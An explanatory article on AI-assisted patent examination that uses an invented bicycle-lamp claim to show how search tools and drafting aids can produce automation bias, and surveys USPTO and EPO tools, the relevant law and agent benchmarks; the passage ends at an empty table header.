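# AI-assisted patent examination: automation bias and the examiner's role in deciding patentability

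## How an examiner decides whether an invention is patentable

In AI-assisted patent examination, patent offices use artificial intelligence to help examiners find earlier documents, compare them with an application, and draft the reasons for a decision. The examiner, an official with scientific or engineering training, still decides whether the invention is patentable. However, people who review automated suggestions tend to accept some wrong ones and overlook what the system left out. The harm this causes depends on which part of the examiner's work the suggestion replaces.

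A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for up to 20 years. Patents granted by mistake can force businesses to pay for technology that may not meet the legal requirements, and a dispute in federal court is expensive, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). The USPTO received about 527,000 new applications in fiscal year 2024 and ended the year with 8,944 examiners. It allots examiners a number of hours for each application, which varies with the technology and the examiner's seniority. One examiner might have 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 for a satellite communication system, while a junior colleague might have 30.2 for the lure. The examiner has to complete every step of the examination in that time.

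### Reading the claims

An application contains a specification, which describes the invention and how to make and use it, and one or more claims. A claim is a numbered sentence that defines what the applicant wants to protect, and it consists of separate features. Take an invented case, in which the applicant claims a bicycle lamp with:

- (a) a forward light sensor,
- (b) a controller that dims the lamp when headlights approach, and
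- (c) a return to full brightness after a fixed delay.

Before comparing the claim with anything, the examiner has to decide what its words cover. Under the USPTO's *Patent Examination Process* (2022), part of the manual that US examiners follow, the examiner takes each feature in turn, finds the parts of the specification that describe it, and gives the claim its broadest reasonable interpretation in light of that description. Even if the lamp's specification mentions only a three-second delay, the examiner may not read "three seconds" into feature (c), because the applicant did not write it there, so the feature covers a delay of any preset length. The claim also does not specify whether the delay runs from when the lamp dims or from when the headlights have passed, so it covers both kinds of lamp. Examiners read claims this broadly because a claim that survives examination at its broadest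 is less likely to cover more than it should once granted.

Some phrases in a claim do not limit it. The manual lists types of wording whose effect the examiner must decide case by case, including statements of intended use and contingent limitations, which apply only if some condition holds. "When headlights approach" is a contingent limitation. This example assumes that the examiner treats it as restricting the claim, so a lamp that dims only when someone presses a switch does not have feature (b).

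### Searching for prior art

Prior art is everything made public before the application's relevant date that the office can use to judge whether the invention is new and inventive. The USPTO's *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* (2013) lists as prior art patents, printed publications, public use, sales and anything else available to the public, in any country, before the effective filing date. US law makes some exceptions, notably for an inventor's own disclosure in the year before filing. It also allows another inventor's earlier US application to count as prior art, even if the office published it only later.

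*AI-assisted patent prior art searching* (Setchi and Spasić, 2020) describes how examiners at the UK Intellectual Property Office search for prior art, based on interviews in early 2019. The examiner picks likely keywords from the claims, summarises the defining part of the invention in a search statement, looks up the classification codes for that technology, and combines codes and keywords into queries. Sifting the results takes the most time. The search statement may contain words that are not in the claims, and examiners often rewrite it several times as they learn what prior art exists.

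Examiners need those other words because patent drafters intentionally paraphrase and applicants like abstract terms that widen their protection. Reading an irrelevant document takes some of the examiner's time, but missing a relevant one may lead to a wrongful grant. Setchi and Spasić point out that an examiner does not need to find every relevant document, since one that is early enough can be enough. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, is therefore only a rough guide to success, because a search that finds nine of ten relevant documents has still failed if the tenth is the only one that discloses the whole invention.

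Suppose three documents were public well before the lamp's filing date. D1 describes a bicycle lamp in nearly the same words as the claim, except that the lamp stays dim until the rider presses a button. D2 describes a "cycle-mounted luminaire" in which a front-facing photodetector registers the beam of an oncoming vehicle and a circuit attenuates the output, which returns to its nominal level after a preset interval. D3 describes a porch lamp that dims when someone presses a switch and returns to full brightness after a set number of seconds.

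### Comparing the documents and deciding novelty

A claim mapping is a table that sets each claim feature against the passage of an earlier document that supposedly discloses it. The rule behind the practice appears in the USPTO's *Examiner's Letter or Action* (2024). An examiner who rejects a claim over a complex document must designate the part relied on, as nearly as practicable, and must explain why the document is pertinent if that is not apparent. For the lamp, a correct mapping looks like this:

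| Claim feature | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Forward light sensor | Yes, in the same words | Yes: "front-facing photodetector" | No |
| (b) Controller dims the lamp when headlights approach | Yes, in the same words | Yes: circuit attenuates output on an oncoming beam | No: dims at a switch |
| (c) Return to full brightness after a fixed delay | No: rider presses a button | Yes: nominal output after a preset interval | Yes, but in a porch lamp |

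A claim is novel if no single earlier disclosure contains all of its features. Under the USPTO's test, an earlier document defeats novelty if it discloses each element explicitly or inherently, arranged as in the claim, and enables a skilled person to make the invention without undue experimentation. The manual's chapter on novelty, which the patent consultancy BlueIron IP reproduces, expressly does not require identical terminology, so D2's vocabulary does not matter. D2 meets the test and defeats the claim on its own, provided that its description is good enough to build from.

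D1 does not, however close its language, because it lacks (c). Nor may the examiner borrow (c) from D3. The EPO's *State of the art under Art. 54(2)*, guidance from the European Patent Office, forbids combining separate items of prior art when considering novelty, and even forbids combining separate embodiments within one document unless the document suggests doing so. (That wording dates from the April 2025 edition, which the EPO's *Guidelines for Examination in the European Patent Office* (2026) replaced on 1 April 2026.)

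A second document can still help the examiner to understand the first. One exercise in the USPTO's *35 U.S.C. 102 & 103 Workshop* (2018), a training course for examiners, concerns a skin treatment with enough of a drug to block a certain chemical process. An earlier document describes the same treatment without mentioning the process, and another explains that the drug works by blocking it. The trainers allow a novelty rejection because the explanation adds no ingredient or step to the treatment. In another exercise, the earlier document reports a trial with one compound and remarks that the claimed compound might be worth considering. The trainers refuse a novelty rejection because an ambiguous document does not disclose the invention, but they accept that the remark could support a rejection for obviousness. If D1 had contained a vague remark about "other ways of restoring brightness",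 that remark could also have supported a rejection for obviousness but not for lack of novelty.

### Deciding obviousness

An examiner refuses a claim for obviousness, or lack of inventive step, if a skilled person would have reached it from what was already known, often by combining documents. Without D2, the lamp's patentability would depend on this ground. The USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) start from three factual matters: the content of the prior art, its differences from the claim, and the level of ordinary skill in the field. D1 differs from the claim only in (c), which D3 contains, but the examiner must still explain why a skilled person would have carried the timer from the porch lamp to the bicycle.

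There is a reasonable case that a skilled person would have used the timer. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), if a technique has improved one device, and a skilled person would see that it would improve similar devices in the same way, using it is obvious unless applying it is beyond that person's skill. Timers are familiar and the result is predictable. But the applicant can reply that a bicycle lamp that brightens too early, unlike a porch lamp, may dazzle a driver who is still approaching, so a designer might well have preferred to wait until the sensor no longer registered headlights. The applicant may also dispute whether D3 is reasonably pertinent to the problem of a cyclist meeting traffic, or offer evidence of unexpected results or of other people's failures. The examiner can use common sense to help fill a gap, but the USPTO, citing a 2016 appeals court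 decision, wants it supported by evidence and a reasoned explanation, particularly where the missing feature is central to the invention, as (c) arguably is here.

European examiners reach the same dispute through a more structured method. The EPO's *Problem‑solution approach* has them choose the closest prior art, state the objective technical problem, and ask whether the claimed solution would have been obvious from there. If D1 is the closest prior art, the problem might be how to restore the light without the rider taking a hand off the handlebar. The EPO's *Determination of the closest prior art* defines the closest prior art as the one document that offers the most promising starting point for reaching the invention, but an examiner can choose only from the documents the search found.

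### The office action and the reply

The examiner sets out the result in an office action, which tells the applicant in writing of any rejections and the reasons for them. The office action also covers requirements that do not depend on prior art, such as usefulness and a clear description. The USPTO tells examiners to confirm that the evidence supports an initial case against a claim before they reject it. The burden is on the office because the US statute entitles an applicant to a patent unless one of the listed obstacles applies, so an examiner who finds none must allow the claim.

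After a rejection, the applicant may amend the claim or argue. If the lamp claim were rejected over D2, the applicant would probably add a feature, and the examiner would then have to compare the narrower claim with the prior art. The applicant would more likely respond to a rejection over D1 and D3 by arguing about porches and traffic. The USPTO's *Understanding the Patent Examination Process* (2020) lists responding completely to the applicant's reply among the examiner's duties. According to GAO, a second review and a final decision follow, and an unsuccessful applicant can then request further examination or appeal.

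### When the AI returns D1 and not D2

An AI search tool might put D1, with its matching vocabulary, at the top of the examiner's results and not return D2. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than its reliability warrants and to check other evidence too little. It leads to two kinds of error.

An examiner makes an error of omission when they miss something because the automated system did not point it out. The examiner reads the list, assumes D1 is the closest document, and never searches for D2 with a query such as "photodetector" and "luminaire". Compared with D1 alone, the claim looks new. If the examiner also has D3, the outcome depends on an argument about obviousness that the applicant may win, even though D2 would have shown that the claim is not new.

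An error of commission is the acceptance of a wrong automated suggestion. Suppose the tool also drafts a claim mapping, and for (c) it cites the paragraph of D1 in which the lamp returns to full brightness. The paragraph exists, but the brightness returns only when the rider presses the button. An examiner who accepts that row without opening D1 will reject the claim for lack of novelty over D1. Because the claim does lack novelty over D2, a simple count of correct outcomes would score the decision as a success even though the reason given is false. The applicant will point out the error, and the examiner may then withdraw the rejection and allow the claim without having found D2. A bad mapping can also favour the applicant, for instance by marking (c) as absent from D2 because the word "delay" never occurs there.

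A missed document alone does not prove automation bias, because examiners who work without AI miss documents too. Setchi and Spasić cite a consensus among researchers that even careful keyword searches often give suboptimal results. The term applies when the examiner stopped searching because of the tool's output, but a single case file is rarely enough to establish this.

The file is a particularly poor guide to omissions. A false row about D1 goes into the office action, where the applicant has every incentive to check it, but a document that nobody opened has no row. The USPTO's *File Wrapper* (2015) requires examiners to record the classifications, databases and queries they used, the dates, and who did the searching, but to leave printouts of results out of the search history. (For searches with ordinary internet search engines, examiners do print the first page of results and any later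 page that lists something they reviewed.) A later reader therefore cannot tell whether D2 was sixtieth in a list of which the examiner read twenty entries, or did not appear at all. Running the query again would help only if neither the database nor the ranking had changed. Asking the examiner would not help either, because the USPTO (2014) instructs its staff not to discuss with outsiders whether they considered a particular document. Under the rule in the USPTO's manual, examiners do not even have to give reasons for allowing a claim. The file for a patent that D2 should have prevented can therefore look the same as the file for a sound one.

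### Three tasks under one name

"AI assistance" can refer to different tasks in this process. Digital Watch's *European Patent Office expands AI use in patent examination*, for example, lists pre-search work and drafting support together. It helps to separate finding documents, comparing them with the claim, and proposing the conclusion, because an examiner has to check each one differently.

If a search tool misses D2, the examiner cannot discover this by reading the tool's list of documents, however carefully, and must search again with different words or classification codes. A tool's comparison of a document with the claim is easier to check, at least in principle, because the examiner can open D1 at the cited paragraph and see that it describes a button, not the delay the tool reported. A proposed conclusion, such as "obvious over D1 in view of D3", depends on a judgement about what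 a lamp designer would have done, and the examiner can test it only by working through the reasons for and against. Even if the examiner compares D1 and D3 with the claim correctly and reasons correctly about the skilled person, missing D2 could still lead to a patent on a lamp that D2 had already disclosed.

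## What patent offices give to AI and what the law reserves for the examiner

Patent offices use AI more for searching than for the other two tasks. By late 2026 the USPTO requires examiners to run an AI search on every application for an ordinary invention, and the EPO has built AI into the start of its searches. Software that compares documents with claims or drafts reasons has mostly not moved beyond trials. Both offices insist that the examiner decides. The legal backing for that assurance varies between countries, and it is stronger when an examiner refuses a patent than when an examiner grants one.

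### Similarity Search and the examiner's discretion

The USPTO's AI tools for examiners date from 2021. In written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Statement of John A. Squires*, the office's director, Squires (2026), said it began with a search tool called More Like This Document and software that assigns classification codes, then added Similarity Search in 2022.

Similarity Search starts from the application, so the examiner does not have to think up keywords. The examiner selects material such as the description and the claims, and trained models return a list of similar American and foreign patent documents. Hanlon (2025) told the examining staff in *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* that they can then emphasise particular classification codes, paragraphs, sentences or words. The tool ranks its results, and the USPTO notes that an examiner can easily refresh them when the applicant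 amends the text. The list contains only patent documents, so the tool would not find a journal article or a product manual that disclosed the lamp. The law firm Osha Bergman Watanabe & Burton objects in *AI Use at the USPTO* that the tool ignores the drawings, which can show a machine more clearly than words.

Examiners of plant applications and utility applications, the ordinary kind, must run the search, but they choose what to do with the list it returns. According to the USPTO's public page on the tool, examiners keep their discretion over whether to apply the results. In August 2025, National Law Review's *Patent Examiner AI Searches* (2025) reported that some technology groups required the search. Squires has since said that the search has been required for every application since July 2025. Hanlon's memo of 24 October 2025 added the requirement to the examiners' manual, with immediate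 effect, for plant and utility applications. Examiners of designs have their own image-search tools. The memo does not require examiners to cite any document from the list.

That discretion lets an examiner disregard D1 but does not add D2 to the list. The USPTO expects examiners to search by other means as well, describing the tool as an addition to other search tools, not a replacement. Lack of time is the obvious obstacle. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 audit, lists wider AI search among the office's measures to reduce its backlog, alongside more applications per examiner and less training.

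Hanlon's memo also requires examiners to record the results of AI searches as well as the query, whereas for ordinary database searches they need not record the results. The printout lists every document the query retrieved, but omits details that would breach the confidentiality of unpublished applications. A later reader can therefore see whether Similarity Search returned D2 and, from the other recorded queries, how much further the examiner searched, but not whether the examiner opened D2.

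USPTO officials have offered two signs that the tool is useful. Jamie Holcombe, then the chief information officer, credited it with 30% of references, according to National Law Review. The publication adds that nobody outside the office knows how often those are the main documents behind a rejection. Squires reports that examiners now put foreign prior art on record more often. Both observations could mean that the tool finds documents examiners would otherwise have missed, that it finds the same documents sooner, or that examiners cite its suggestions because they are at hand.

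### AI results that the applicant sees first

In October 2025 the USPTO began the Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot (ASAP!), which sent AI search results to the applicant before any examiner took up the case. An internal USPTO tool used the application's classification, description, claims and abstract to search US patents, published US applications and foreign patent documents. The applicant received up to ten documents, which the tool ranked from most to least relevant. The applicant could then amend the claims, ask the office to defer examination, abandon the application and recover some fees, or do nothing.

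Suppose the lamp's applicant receives a list with D1 at the top. D1 lacks only the fixed delay, so the applicant might rewrite the claim to put more weight on the delay before the examiner has read it. If the list omits D2, the applicant has refined the claim against the wrong document. The examiner then runs the compulsory search and may well use the same tool, since Squires describes the pilot as using the office's internal AI patent search tool. The tool could easily miss the same document again.

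The list has little official standing. Examiners must consider the documents on it as they would any others they find while searching, but need not cite one unless they use it to reject a claim. A document that neither the examiner nor the applicant cites does not appear on the front of the patent, although the notice stays in the application file. If the applicant later files a continuing application, which builds on the first one, the examiner will not necessarily look at the list again. The USPTO states that the notice is not a notification under section 132 of the patent statute, which governs rejections, so it contains no reasons and sets no deadline.

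Few applicants took part. The USPTO had planned to accept at least 1,600 applications, while IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* puts the number of places at 3,200. According to the same article, the office had received 169 petitions and granted 76 by 16 April 2026. The granted petitions amount to under 5% of even the lower target. By then the office had waived the $450 fee, and it extended the deadline to 1 June to learn more about the programme's effectiveness, according to *USPTO Extends AI-Based Search Pilot Program* (Perez, 2026).

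IPWatchdog takes the low participation as a sign that patent lawyers doubted the quality of the results, and one participant complained there that none of the ten documents would support a reasonable rejection. But applicants also had to petition on the day of filing and enrol in an electronic correspondence scheme, and some may not have wanted awkward documents in the file earlier than necessary. The pilot has closed, and Osha Bergman Watanabe & Burton remark that the office has published little about it since. GAO had already found in 2025 that the USPTO did not evaluate the outcomes of seven of 14 pilots. Data from a few dozen volunteers would in any case reveal little about how examiners respond to such a list.

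### Generative AI for supervisors, and plans for everyone else

Generative AI would expand the USPTO's use of AI from finding documents to comparing them and proposing conclusions. National Law Review describes an earlier internal memo in which Holcombe restricted generative AI because of concerns about security and bias, but left approved tools such as Similarity Search available. By June 2025 the USPTO had listed help with drafting office actions among its future projects, and in March 2026 Squires included "Office action creation and review" among the tools in development.

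The fullest public account comes from a webinar that senior USPTO officials gave on 29 April 2026. *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026), a summary by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, reports that the office gave supervisory patent examiners an approved generative tool between July and September 2025 to gather their views and see whether it improved quality or saved time. Starting with supervisors limits the number of live cases at risk. Supervisors are also better placed than new examiners to notice a bad draft, so their approval would not show that a new examiner could use the tool safely.

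The planned functions cover nearly every step of examination. The tool would:

- draft an interpretation of the claims and a summary of the invention, with links to its sources;
- trace earlier applications to establish the effective filing date;
- set claim features against passages of earlier documents, with exact citations;
- suggest combinations of documents and draft the argument for obviousness; and
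- flag unclear or unsupported claims, and lay out the steps for deciding whether the subject matter is eligible for a patent at all.

Over the following year the office planned small pilots, designed with examiners and kept apart from its normal systems. They would cover claim interpretation, summaries, claim mapping and eligibility. Obviousness arguments are not among these first pilots, which makes sense if the office wants to begin with output that an examiner can check against a text. Claim interpretation is still risky because every later step depends on it. If the tool's outline wrongly described feature (c) of the lamp as a three-second delay, an examiner who accepted the outline might logically conclude that D2's unspecified "preset interval" did not disclose the feature. The claim mapping would then be wrong even though every citation in it was accurate.

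Snell & Wilmer report four guardrails that the speakers presented as non-negotiable:

1. The examiner stays the author of record and takes the final decision.
2. For each suggestion, the tool must show which sources it came from.
3. The office must run the tool in a secure environment that it has authorised.
4. The system must be explainable and auditable.

The requirement for traceable sources helps the examiner most in practice. It would expose a citation to a paragraph that does not exist and take the examiner straight to the paragraph of D1 in which the rider presses a button. But the examiner still has to read that paragraph, and a false row with a precise citation may look more trustworthy than one with a vague citation. The requirement does not help with D2, because an omission has no source to trace. The security requirement protects applicants' unpublished inventions and has no bearing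 on whether the examiner's judgement is independent. An audit could help show whether it is, if the office kept each draft alongside the examiner's final version and could see what examiners changed. The published wording does not specify whether the office keeps these drafts.

Making examiners authors of record settles who is responsible for a draft, but not how much work they must do before they put their name to it. Barry Schindler, then a deputy commissioner for patents, promised that the office would expand the tools only if they demonstrably helped examiners to produce "clearer, faster, and more defensible work". Snell & Wilmer list the measures as time saved, the clarity of first office actions, changes in what happens after a final rejection, and examiner satisfaction. None directly counts the wrong suggestions that examiners accepted or the documents that they missed, and an examiner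 who approved everything quickly could do well on most of them. *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (Dutta, 2026) summarises a call by the Commerce Department's inspector general for better governance of the office's AI tools.

Ordinary examiners could not use generative AI for official examination at the time of the webinar, which remains the latest clear public statement of the rule. Some reports about Scout, the office's internal chatbot, can suggest otherwise. In February 2026 MeriTalk reported that Scout had gone agencywide, but the acting chief information officer described a "slow roll beta" with perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 users. The office had loaded the examining manual into Scout so that new examiners could ask it about procedure instead of asking a supervisor. Answering those questions is very different from judging whether an earlier document discloses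 a claimed feature. An undated newsletter from Osha Bergman Watanabe & Burton describes Scout functions that summarise applications and look for problems with the description or the clarity of the claims, but says that only administrative staff could use these so far.

Since then USPTO leaders have talked mostly about future plans. In August 2026 Stanford Law School's *Patent Examiners Lead, Tools Support* (2026) advertised a talk by Schindler, by then acting commissioner for patents, on the office's "examination-specific AI tool". In October Graham (2026), in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, quoted Schindler as saying that agents in examiners' hands could shorten the review process to one year. Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. In February Squires had put the average time from filing to final outcome at 27.9 months. Schindler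 was describing an ambition, and his remarks did not change what examiners are permitted to do. On the public record, an ordinary examiner must run Similarity Search, can put procedural questions to Scout if they have access, and may not use a generative tool to map the claims or write the rejection.

### The European Patent Office's approach

The EPO gives AI a similar role in searching but describes how its tool works in more detail. In *Searching for prior art in the age of AI* (Aledo Lopez), the office's chief operating officer explains that PreSearch merges results from several methods, called providers, into one ranked list. Some providers collect documents that the applicant or other patent offices have cited, and others look for distinctive terms from the application. AI-based providers compare the meaning of texts, follow chains of citations, and use a language model to generate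 search markers from the claims. The list covers scientific and other non-patent literature as well as patents, so it could include the journal article or manual that Similarity Search cannot return.

Combining search methods can help when one of them misses a document. The office machine-translates documents into English, then converts them into vectors, lists of numbers that let software compare meanings. This comparison might match "luminaire" with "lamp" where a keyword provider would not. But the examiner receives a single merged ranking, which can hide that only one provider found a document, or that the others found nothing. The language model's search markers also take over part of the examiner's first task, thinking of the different words another engineer might have used.

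Aledo Lopez calls the office's policy "human-centric". Examiners decide which documents are relevant and how to cite them, and they remain responsible for every final decision. The office checks AI outputs against its own document collections, which should keep invented documents out of a search. The search division, made up of the examiners responsible for the search, also checks every search report and written opinion before the office issues it. These safeguards apply to the documents the search lists, and a colleague reviewing a report based on one document has no particular reason to suspect that the search missed another.

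The EPO planned a pilot for early 2026 in which AI would help draft office actions. Aledo Lopez presents it as a way to supply standard formulations and "basic legal reasoning" so that examiners can concentrate on substance. But such text is hard to separate from substance. A standard paragraph on obviousness might state that a skilled person "would have" used the timer from D3, which is the point the examiner needs to decide. The division of labour is much clearer if the draft states only the legal test and leaves its application to the facts blank.

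### Trademark classification as a contrast

The USPTO has moved faster with trademarks, where some of the output is easier to check. In March 2026 it launched Class ACT, an AI agent that sorts new trademark applications. The USPTO says the tool assigns international classes of goods and services, codes for design elements, and pseudo marks, which are alternative spellings that help people find a name. The work used to take about five months, and Squires said it now takes minutes or seconds. By July the tool had analysed 250,000 applications, according to the USPTO's *Head of the class*. The office opened Scout to all its trademark examining attorneys on 1 July, while the last clear rule for patent examiners still barred generative AI from official examination.

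IPWatchdog attributes the difference partly to the task. Classification has defined inputs and outputs that a person can verify, and examining attorneys review the tool's work before it takes effect. If Class ACT labels a drawing of a bicycle as a boat, anyone who looks at the drawing can see the mistake. The possible codes also form a fixed list, unlike prior art, so a reviewer who suspects a gap can check the others. A missing design code can still do harm, because the logo may not turn up when someone later searches for similar ones, but the reviewer has everything needed to notice the omission.

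### Who has to examine a patent application

The US patent statute requires an examination but does not specify how much of it a person must do. Section 131 of title 35 requires the Director to "cause an examination to be made" and to issue the patent if the applicant appears entitled to it. Under section 132, the Director must notify the applicant of any rejection, giving reasons and information that helps the applicant decide whether to continue. If the applicant persists, the office must examine the application again. Section 134 refers to a human examiner, allowing appeals from "the decision of the primary examiner". An office regulation, 37 C.F.R. 1.104, also requires the examiner to thoroughly study the application and investigate the available prior art. The office can amend that regulation without congressional approval.

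Courts have read the duty to give reasons as a duty to give notice. In *In re Jung* (2011), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held that a rejection does not meet this duty if it is too uninformative for the applicant to recognise and answer the grounds. The false mapping of D1 would pass that test because it cites a document and a paragraph, so the applicant can see how to reply. The rejection would then fail on its merits, but not because the examiner had left the comparison to a machine.

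In *Machine Learning at the Patent Office* (2019), Duke law professor Arti Rai treats AI at the USPTO as a problem of administrative law. The central difficulty is how an agency can explain decisions to which machine learning has contributed. This is less of a problem for rejections, because an applicant can read the prior-art document cited against a claim and dispute it without knowing why a model ranked it as it did. An allowance is harder to explain because the reason the search found no better prior art depends partly on the model. Yet US examiners need not give reasons for allowing a claim, even though the tool's influence is harder to see in an allowance than in a rejection.

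The European Patent Convention is more specific about who decides. Article 18 makes an examining division of three technically qualified examiners responsible for each application, although one of them normally does the work up to the decision. The division can add a legally qualified member, and it decides by vote. Under Article 113, it may base a decision only on grounds and evidence that the parties have had a chance to comment on, and the convention's implementing rules require reasons for any decision open to appeal. Drafting software could not replace the division without a change to the convention, but it could supply all three members with the same draft and list of documents. Review by three examiners is a stronger safeguard when the second and third check the evidence themselves than when they rely on the first examiner's summary.

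British and Japanese law also names the examiner. Section 17 of the UK Patents Act 1977 has the examiner carry out "such investigation as in his opinion is reasonably practicable and necessary" to identify the documents needed. The extent of the search therefore depends on the examiner's opinion, and it is unclear whether an examiner who stopped because a tool had run out of suggestions would have formed one. Japan's Patent Act requires the Commissioner to have an examiner examine applications, and the examiner must notify the applicant of the reasons before refusing a patent. Both statutes would allow an examiner to use AI, and neither sets a minimum amount of independent searching or reading.

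### Whether EU rules on AI and automated decisions apply

The EU's AI Act addresses over-reliance on AI more directly than any of these patent statutes. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls "automation bias". Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But being aware of automation bias does not guarantee that a person will resist it, and the Act does not set how many errors an overseer must catch.

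Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably does not cover patent examination. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the main list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, does not mention patents. The nearest entry covers AI that helps a judicial authority research facts and law and apply the law to a case, but a national patent office is normally an administrative body, not a court. A claim-mapping tool might therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it in a dispute over a patent's validity, but not when an examiner uses it to grant the patent.

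EU regulations such as the Act do not directly bind the EPO, which is an international organisation under its own treaty and has members outside the EU, such as Switzerland, Turkey and the UK. The EPO can choose to follow Article 14 as a model. National offices in the EU are generally subject to the Act, but Article 14 would apply only if they used a system in one of the high-risk categories.

The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date for its rules on Annex III systems to apply, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Neither date affects a patent office whose examination tools fall outside that category.

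Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, the rule does not cover a decision that a human signs. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder to argue in its *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay, and a bank then refused that person a loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the person would otherwise lose protection, because the agency could treat its score as mere preparation and the bank might be unable to explain it.

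The AI Act treats preparatory work in almost the opposite way. Under Article 6, a system on the high-risk list can be exempt from high-risk status if it only performs a preparatory task for an assessment and does not pose a significant risk, for example by materially influencing the outcome. The two rules can be reconciled, because a score that a bank nearly always follows does influence the outcome. But they start from different assumptions, and the AI Act's are much more favourable to a supplier of drafting software.

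If *SCHUFA* applied to patents, how often examiners depart from a tool's proposal would matter a great deal. A ranked list of documents would probably not count as a decision, since the examiner still has to compare the documents with the claim. A proposed finding of "obvious over D1 in view of D3" might count as one if examiners nearly always accepted it. Patent applicants would still struggle to use the rule, because the GDPR protects individuals, while many applicants are companies, and because a tool that compares a lamp with earlier lamps assesses an invention, not a person.

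An individual inventor has a slightly better argument. In *Nowak* (2017), the same court held that a candidate's written examination answers were personal data, partly because they reflected the candidate's knowledge and thinking, and a patent application could be seen in a similar way. Applying Article 22 on that basis would still be a stretch, and the argument would not help a competitor harmed by a patent that the office should have refused, because the tool did not process the competitor's data. The EPO has its own data protection rules and is not subject to the GDPR.

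### What the examiner's signature guarantees

The practical value of a "final decision-maker" depends on who can challenge the decision. Suppose an examiner, without reading D1, signs an AI draft that rejects the lamp claim over it. At the USPTO, the applicant can reply and, after a second rejection, appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board. At the EPO, the applicant can ask for a hearing before the division and later go to the Boards of Appeal. These procedures test the reasons for the rejection and would probably expose the false row, but they would not normally establish whether the examiner had read D1.

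American administrative law makes that last question particularly difficult. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about livestock market fees, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", although it allowed assistants to sift and analyse the evidence first. That principle seems to support requiring examiners to consider the documents personally, but when the dispute returned in 1941, the court ruled that courts should not probe the mental processes by which an official had reached a decision. Later cases allow exceptions, for instance on a strong showing of bad faith, but accepting a plausible draft too readily would rarely amount to bad faith.

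When the examiner allows a patent because nobody found D2, the applicant has no reason to complain. In Europe anyone can oppose the patent within nine months of grant, and in the United States a challenger can ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board to review it, but someone first has to find D2 and decide that a challenge is worth the money. Squires describes two measures that could help examiners learn from these challengers. One is a training series based on cases in which the board's proceedings revealed possible examination errors. The other invites challengers to disclose the databases and queries that led them to the prior art. A challenger who found D2 by searching for "photodetector" and "luminaire" could show the office how its own search had failed. Squires also reports that the director has decided more than 1,000 requests to turn challenges away on discretionary grounds, and has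 proposed rules to reduce repeated challenges. If the office declines to hear more of these challenges, it will learn less about the documents its examiners and their tools have missed.

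## What AI search and examination systems find and miss

People who challenge patents find missed documents one patent at a time. Benchmarks cover more applications, because researchers can run AI systems on hundreds of past ones and compare the output with what the examiners cited and decided. In the most realistic benchmark so far, the best system found just under half of the documents the examiners cited, but its decision matched theirs on 87% of applications.

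### From matching words to searching agents

The simplest search tools match words. A Boolean query such as "bicycle AND lamp AND delay" returns the documents that contain all three words. Ranking formulas such as BM25 don't require every word. They score each document by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for document length. Neither method would connect the claim's "lamp" with D2's "luminaire" unless the searcher typed both words.

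Embedding search, which the EPO's PreSearch includes, gives D2 a better chance of appearing because its model has learned to give related texts similar vectors. The tool ranks documents by cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction.

An agent built on a language model can use all of these tools, writing its own queries and deciding from the results what to do next. *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment in which an agent can run Boolean, BM25 and embedding searches. Within 50 steps, the agent must submit a draft office action and the references it relies on. The search results show only a document's title, abstract and bibliographic details, so the agent must open the document to see more, such as its claims. If D2's abstract mentioned the photodetector and the dimming circuit but left out the preset interval, an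 agent that did not open D2 would have little reason to prefer it to D1.

### Why similar wording is not disclosure

Suppose a tool scored each feature of the lamp claim against each document from 0 to 1. D1 might score 0.95 for the sensor, 0.95 for the dimming and 0.60 for the return to full brightness, since its sentence about the button shares most of the claim's words. D2, which uses different vocabulary, might score 0.75 for each feature. D1 would rank first, with an average of 0.83. But novelty depends on the feature that matches least well, not the average, and D1 has no fixed delay. The individual scores do not settle novelty either, because a button described in the claim's words and a timer described in different words could both score 0.60.

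There is direct evidence that similarity is a poor test of disclosure. *Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) introduces FiNE-Patents, a set of 3,658 claims from European applications in computing and communications. For the rejected claims, it records which passages of an earlier document the examiner cited against each feature. For the granted claims, it identifies the new features by the words that applicants added to overcome the rejection. The paper tests a simple rule that treats a feature as disclosed if any passage of the earlier document has an embedding similarity to it above 0.5. The rule identified only 12.6% of the added text as new, apparently because nearly every feature resembled some passage. A large language model that examined the features one at a time identified 81.8%, but applicants had added only about half of the text it marked as new.

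### How many of the examiners' documents the agents found

PatEx-Bench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, contains 1,000 US applications in their original form, from all fields of technology. The AI agents search 1,011,901 patent documents and 52,105 scientific papers, and may use only those published before the application's filing date. The answer key lists the documents the examiner cited in the first office action, about three per application.

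Wang and colleagues measure recall at three stages: the share of those documents that the agent retrieved, the share it opened, and the share it used in its own office action. An agent that retrieved two of three cited documents, then opened and used one, would score 67%, 33% and 33% for that application. The table gives averages for six of the 13 models.

| Model | Correct decision (%) | Retrieved (%) | Opened (%) | Used (%) |
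|---|---|---|---|---|
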